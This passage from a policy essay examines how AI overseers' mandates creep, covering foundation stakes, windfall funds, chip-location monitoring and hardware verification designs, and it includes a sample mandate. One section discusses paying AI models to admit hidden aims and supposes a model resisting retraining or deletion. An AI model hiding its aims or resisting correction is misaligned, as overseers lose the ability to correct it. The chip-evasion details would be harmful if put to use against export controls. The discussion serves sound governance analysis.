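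California's condition that OpenAI stay in the state shows how an overseer's work can take on a second purpose. The condition makes it easier for the attorney general to supervise the charity's assets, but it also keeps jobs and tax revenue in California, which has nothing to do with charity law.

The foundation also has a conflict of interest. If its safety committee stopped a release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation's stake would fall by about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation, money that could have paid for medical research. The rule that directors must ignore profits on safety questions is meant to deal with this conflict. But the foundation would still lose the money, and people responsible for a charity's wealth may find it hard to vote to reduce it.

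### Funds fed by AI profits

Several people have proposed much larger funds to share the gains from AI with the public. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to give away part of any profits large enough to matter to the whole world economy. In 2021, Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large American companies, payable in shares to a national fund that would distribute money to citizens. Both remain proposals, so any account of how their custodians would behave is inference.

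Suppose an AI company promises a public fund 10 per cent of its yearly profits above $20 billion. One year it makes a profit of $50 billion, so the fund receives $3 billion. The next year its sales are the same, but it spends an extra $15 billion on research. Its profit falls to $35 billion, and the fund's income halves to $1.5 billion.

A careful trustee would ask to see the company's accounts to check that the research spending was real. If the company had moved some of its profits to a subsidiary abroad, the trustee would need the subsidiary's accounts too. If the spending was real but wasteful, the trustee might seek a say in future budgets. Each request would protect the fund's beneficiaries. The Ottoman debt administration had a similar reason to help silk growers, since part of its revenue came from a silk tax.

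A fund that holds shares, as Altman proposed, doesn't have to argue about the definition of profit. But its shares would normally carry votes, and a national fund could become one of the largest owners of every big AI company. Its managers would have to decide how to vote on directors, mergers and perhaps safety policy, and they might not vote for caution. If the fund made yearly payments to millions of citizens, a rule that delayed a profitable model would reduce those payments, and the fund could end up lobbying against the rule.

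### Money promised to AI systems

The least developed proposals concern money for AI systems. Some safety researchers have suggested paying a model that admits to having aims its makers did not intend, to give it a reason to cooperate instead of hiding them. In a small experiment reported in January 2025, researchers promised a version of Anthropic's Claude a few thousand dollars for causes of its choice if it objected to its training openly. An AI system can't own a bank account, so larger promises would need a person or an institution to hold the money, but no trustees with that standing duty exist yet.

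An AI model is harder to identify as a beneficiary than a human child, and a trustee can't count on it to ask questions later, as a child might after growing up. A model may run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer can retrain it or switch it off. Before paying, the trustee would have to decide whether a retrained model was still the one that had earned the money, which could require access to the developer's records and perhaps to the model itself. If the developer planned to delete the model, the trustee's duty to it might lead them to try to stop the deletion, and someone hired to look after a modest sum would then be seeking a say in which models an AI company could retire.

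The developer could prevent much of this by promising a fixed donation to a named charity. The trustee would then have to make one payment and would need to know very little about the model. But a model worried about being altered might find such a promise less attractive, which would defeat its purpose. The developer could also train the model to ask for whatever suited the company, and a trustee without access to the training records could not tell.

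## What would keep such monitors to their task?

An honest trustee may need a developer's training records, and an honest chip monitor may need to know who rents the chips. Limits in a mandate can settle in advance what the overseer may do about those needs and who has to agree to anything more, though they don't remove the needs.

### Limits on powers and time

A closed list names everything an overseer may do and forbids the rest. This stops the overseer from treating its purpose as a grant of power, since a purpose such as "prevent smuggling" could justify searching almost anything. Apple had a firm basis for refusing its monitor's wider demands once the appeals court had specified what he could examine. A list fails if one of its terms can be read broadly, as "taxation law" was in Australia, or if it ends by allowing additions.

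Early versions of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Secretary an open-ended mandate. The first House draft, from May 2025, told the Secretary to study checks on what chips were running and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The added mechanisms could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate. A draft from that July added that nothing in the Act directed the department to require a kill switch, but it did not forbid the department from requiring one, as a closed list would have. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), no longer obliged the Secretary to impose "enhanced" mechanisms but still allowed it.

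A sunset clause works better with an exit test that anyone can measure, such as the balanced budget that let the League of Nations' commissioner leave Hungary on time. Sunset clauses tend to fail at renewal. American presidents routinely renew national emergencies, and a government can also refuse to renew a useful monitor to win an unrelated concession. A chip monitor isn't overseeing the repayment of a debt, so it needs a different exit test. For example, it could stop tracking a chip once the chip no longer needs an export licence.

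An amendment rule can require the host's consent to any new power. Nuclear inspectors needed each country's agreement to the wider access they sought after 1997, and countries that refused kept their old terms. But requiring consent gives a host little protection if refusal would be ruinous, as it was for Egypt in 1880. A mandate can reduce this pressure by letting a country that refuses keep the chips and terms it already has. Even then, the hosts that cause the most concern are the most likely to refuse.

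### Dividing the work

A mandate can also split the work, so that one body watches, another holds the money or the keys, and a third decides on penalties. The New York bank that sold stamps for Honduras's creditors handled their money for years without gaining a say in the country's budget. The division fails if the body that decides on penalties always follows the watcher's advice.

A single chip can also combine monitoring and enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would let a regulator determine where they are. The same chips could determine their own location and restrict their operation in places under export controls, so a software change could turn a location check into an enforcement tool. Nvidia already combines some of these jobs, since it monitors customers' servers and decides who gets its next chips. TecnoAndroid's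 *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the company's tracking program collects data on those servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

If several principals each have a veto, the most reluctant of them has to agree to any formal expansion of the mandate. In Egypt in 1896, a court sided with the French and Russian debt commissioners who objected to paying for a war from the reserve. Vetoes do less to stop an overseer from gradually expanding its role in practice, because divided principals supervise badly. A veto can also prevent an overseer from doing its job at all, as Russia's did to the UN's investigators of chemical attacks in Syria.

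An overseer with a capped budget and staff has to choose between its old task and a new one, which is why the US Justice Department now limits what corporate monitors may spend. But a cap can also push the work onto other people. UN inspectors in Iraq, for example, relied on American codebreakers and lost control of what they had overheard. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) favours checks that exporters or accredited auditors could carry out, although no accreditation system exists yet. Under such a plan, oversight could grow greatly while the bureau stayed the same size.

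Limits on data specify what the overseer may collect, who may see it and when the overseer must delete it. Hans Blix's rule that UN inspectors in Iraq pass nothing back to intelligence services was one such limit. Deleting data is safer than promising to guard it, because the pressure to use it for other purposes lasts as long as the data exists. Rehman, a blogger who wants stricter chip controls, regrets that the bill doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to record where every exported chip is and who uses it, because the records could later help to verify a treaty. That might be a good use, but it is also function creep, planned before the register exists. The first House draft only required the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" when adding further mechanisms, which rules out very little.

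An independent court lets the host challenge the overseer before judges who have no stake in the outcome. This is less help to a small company that can't afford to sue. It is also less help to Venezuela, because the American order on Venezuelan oil money creates no right that the country could enforce. The court also needs the power to suspend an inspection while it decides, because a later ruling can't undo what inspectors have already learned.

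### Checks that reveal less

Technical limits control what the overseer can see in the first place. Suppose an inspector has a secret set of questions about nerve agents and a company has a secret model. With confidential computing, they can test the model with those questions on a chip that keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed-off part of the processor.

The two sides first agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model and prints only a score. The chip loads the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. Once both sides have checked the signature, the inspector sends the encrypted questions and the company sends the encrypted model. Both sides get the score without seeing each other's secrets.

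Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-funded government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the feature could not cover work spread across several chips, as large models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The inspector would also have to confirm that the company's customers were getting the model that was tested.

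Petrie and colleagues propose a device that could show whether a company had kept to a limit while revealing little else. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case and have access to everything that went in and out. The devices would combine their records into a single signed statement. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a company trains a model in three data centres, using 3, 2.2 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The monitor would learn that the total was below 10^26, but not that it was 7.2 × 10^25 or how the company had divided the work.

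Narrow answers can still reveal a lot if the monitor chooses the questions. It could ask whether the total was below 5 × 10^25, then below 7.5 × 10^25, and keep halving the range. Ten questions would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. The mandate therefore has to specify the question as well as the form of the answer.

Such a device provides no information about chips that don't have one, so it can't rule out a secret data centre full of ordinary chips. Its security would depend on its casing. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would erase the key it uses to sign its statements, and it could also destroy the AI chip. The design keeps this self-destruct circuit separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

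| Method | State in late 2026 | What the monitor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips on site | In use | Whatever is visible in the building | The owner can stage the visit |
| Timing a chip's replies | Prototype, with Nvidia developing its own version | Approximate location | Blind while chips are in transit, and open to faked delays |
| Confidential computing | On sale | The result of an agreed program | May not withstand a government |
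| Second processor in a sealed case | Research | Whether the company kept to a limit | Must resist tampering by a government |
| Rules that rivals sign jointly | Research | Nothing by itself | Deadlock |

Nvidia seems more confident about location checks in private than its industry group has been in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. The sealed device is much further from use and remains a proposal, though in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

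### Who controls the updates?

All of these devices need software updates, and an update can widen a mandate without an amendment. The next update could make a chip that reports its location also report how busy it is, and a later update could stop it from running in the wrong country. In the plan Avellar and Grunewald describe, chipmakers would write the location software and run the servers that time the replies. Nvidia's current tracking program is open source, so customers can look for changes in the part that runs on their own machines, but that doesn't show them what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud.

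*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a way for rival governments to share control of devices that enforce rules. Each government would hold a secret key, and the devices would accept a new set of rules only if all the governments had signed it. Each set would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep running the old rules. If the governments couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the current set.

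With three governments, a new rule would need three signatures and an extension would need two. One government could block a new rule, but it would take two to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew the old one. If one signature were enough for an extension, two governments could no longer do this, but a government could sign a stricter rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centres.

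Other designs would limit future rules directly. Devices could always let small groups of chips run any calculation, whatever governments agreed later, though this would be difficult to build into early versions. Or owners could decline any update they disliked, so rules could only become looser. That would protect owners from abuse but stop governments from responding to a new danger. Designers might also want to ban rules that single out one country's chips, but nobody has found a way to state such a ban precisely enough for a machine to apply.

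A simpler device would block nothing and would respond only to queries its owner had approved. The owner could always refuse, but might then have to go without an export licence that depended on the answer.

### A mandate for locating chips

Suppose the United States and several countries that buy its chips set up a Chip Location Office. Its mandate might read:

1. **Powers.** The Office may ask the chips on the attached list for their location, to within 50 kilometres. It may enter a data centre at 24 hours' notice to confirm that those chips are genuine and working. It may do nothing else, and it may not ask what a chip is calculating or slow or stop it.
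2. **Findings.** The Office reports each chip as present, missing or unverified to the host country and the exporting country. Those governments decide what to do.
3. **Data.** The Office deletes location readings after 90 days unless a chip is missing. Governments may use its findings only to enforce the export licence for that chip. The Office publishes the number of requests it receives for any other use.
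4. **Software.** An update to the chips' location software needs signatures from the chipmaker, the Office and an expert whom the host countries choose. Two signatures are enough for an urgent security repair, which expires after 30 days.
5. **Budget.** The Office may spend up to $20 million a year and employ up to 60 people. It may not borrow staff from governments.
6. **Changes.** A new power, purpose or type of chip needs the written consent of each country where it will apply. A country that refuses keeps its existing chips on the existing terms.
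7. **Disputes.** A host country or chip owner may appeal to three independent judges, who can suspend the disputed act and must rule within 30 days.
8. **End.** The mandate ends after five years unless all members renew it. It ends earlier if outside testers secretly move some chips and the Office misses more than a fifth of them two years running.

The budget is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of timing servers, which would leave at least $7.5 million for inspectors and everything else.

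If 2,000 chips in one data centre stopped replying, inspectors might find the right serial numbers on every server and still be looking at dummies. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald recount that it involved dummy servers with copied labels, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

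A year later, the Office's members lower their threshold for dangerous training from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so older chips and smaller data centres matter more. Then an allied intelligence service asks where a foreign bank rents its computing power.

| Clause | Smuggling case | Lower training threshold | Ally's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Lets inspectors check whether the servers work | Forbids questions about training | Keeps the Office from learning what the bank runs |
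| Findings | Leaves the pursuit of smugglers to the police | Gives the Office nothing to report about training | Leaves the ally off the list of recipients |
| Data | Preserves readings for the missing chips | Bars governments from using findings to enforce the training rule | Forbids the use and counts the request |
| Software | Allows a quick repair if the smugglers found a flaw | Lets the hosts' expert block an update that measures training | Lets the hosts' expert block a new data feed |
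| Budget | Limits how many other sites inspectors can visit | Leaves little money for extra chips | Bars the ally from lending staff |
| Changes | Makes the Office seek consent before it demands ownership records | Lets each country refuse to add older chips | Requires host consent for a new purpose |
| Disputes | Lets an owner contest a false alarm | Lets an owner stop an inspection that looks for training | Lets the owner of the chips contest a disclosure |
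| End | Tests whether the Office notices moved chips | Lets members reconsider within five years | Prevents a later request for data from a closed office |

The mandate works least well against the smugglers. The Office will want to know who owns the company that ran the data centre, and the chips may be gone by the time the host agrees. On training, the members get the narrow body they asked for, but they will have to find someone else to enforce the new threshold. The ally could try to get around the data clause by asking the exporting government for the findings it already has, and the owner of the chips might never hear about it. The ally could also ask Nvidia, whose own tracking data the mandate doesn't cover.

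### The case for a looser mandate

If a mandate limits monitors to a closed list of checks, smugglers can read it and prepare for those checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite the nuclear inspectors' failure in Iraq as a warning, and want chip monitors to combine several methods and follow up anything suspicious. Better algorithms also keep making fixed training thresholds obsolete.

Vetoes can leave such gaps open. If every government must sign a new rule, the government most willing to accept a danger decides how strict the rule is. Procedures without vetoes can also be slow. Rehman calculates that, in the worst case, improved security mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Chip Security Act passes.

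A monitor that can't adapt to evasion may also be replaced by harsher measures. If inspectors can't find smuggled chips, the exporting government could ban chip sales to the whole country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the related argument that governments convinced AI poses a nuclear-scale danger would impose some oversight anyway, and that shared devices could make it more private and less one-sided. This is a good reason to let a monitor adapt, but its mandate still has to specify who decides on any changes.

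Much of the conflict eases if a mandate is strict about purposes, penalties and data but looser about methods. The powers clause could allow any method that reveals only whether a chip is present and working. The Office could then use another idea from Avellar and Grunewald and require an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The Office would learn no more about what the chips do. In an emergency, the members could grant a new power for 90 days without waiting for the host's consent. Governments might then declare a new emergency every 90 days, so the mandate should require the host's consent for any extension.

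### Telling adaptation from creep

Almost any change can look reasonable afterwards, so a useful test relies on what people could know beforehand. A change is open adaptation if an outsider can answer four questions from documents published before it took effect:

- What did the original purpose require that the old rules prevented?
- What exactly may the overseer do now?
- Who agreed, and could the host have refused and kept what it had?
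- How can the old limit come back?

The nuclear agency's Additional Protocol does well on this test because its text was public, each country could decline it, and Iran later stopped applying it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips does less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its reasons and the details, but the countries where the data centres stand had no vote. The secret American eavesdropping in Iraq fails every part of the test.

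The test works for software too. If Nvidia's tracking program began to record how hard each chip was working, a reader could not answer any of the four questions from a release note that mentioned only "improved telemetry".
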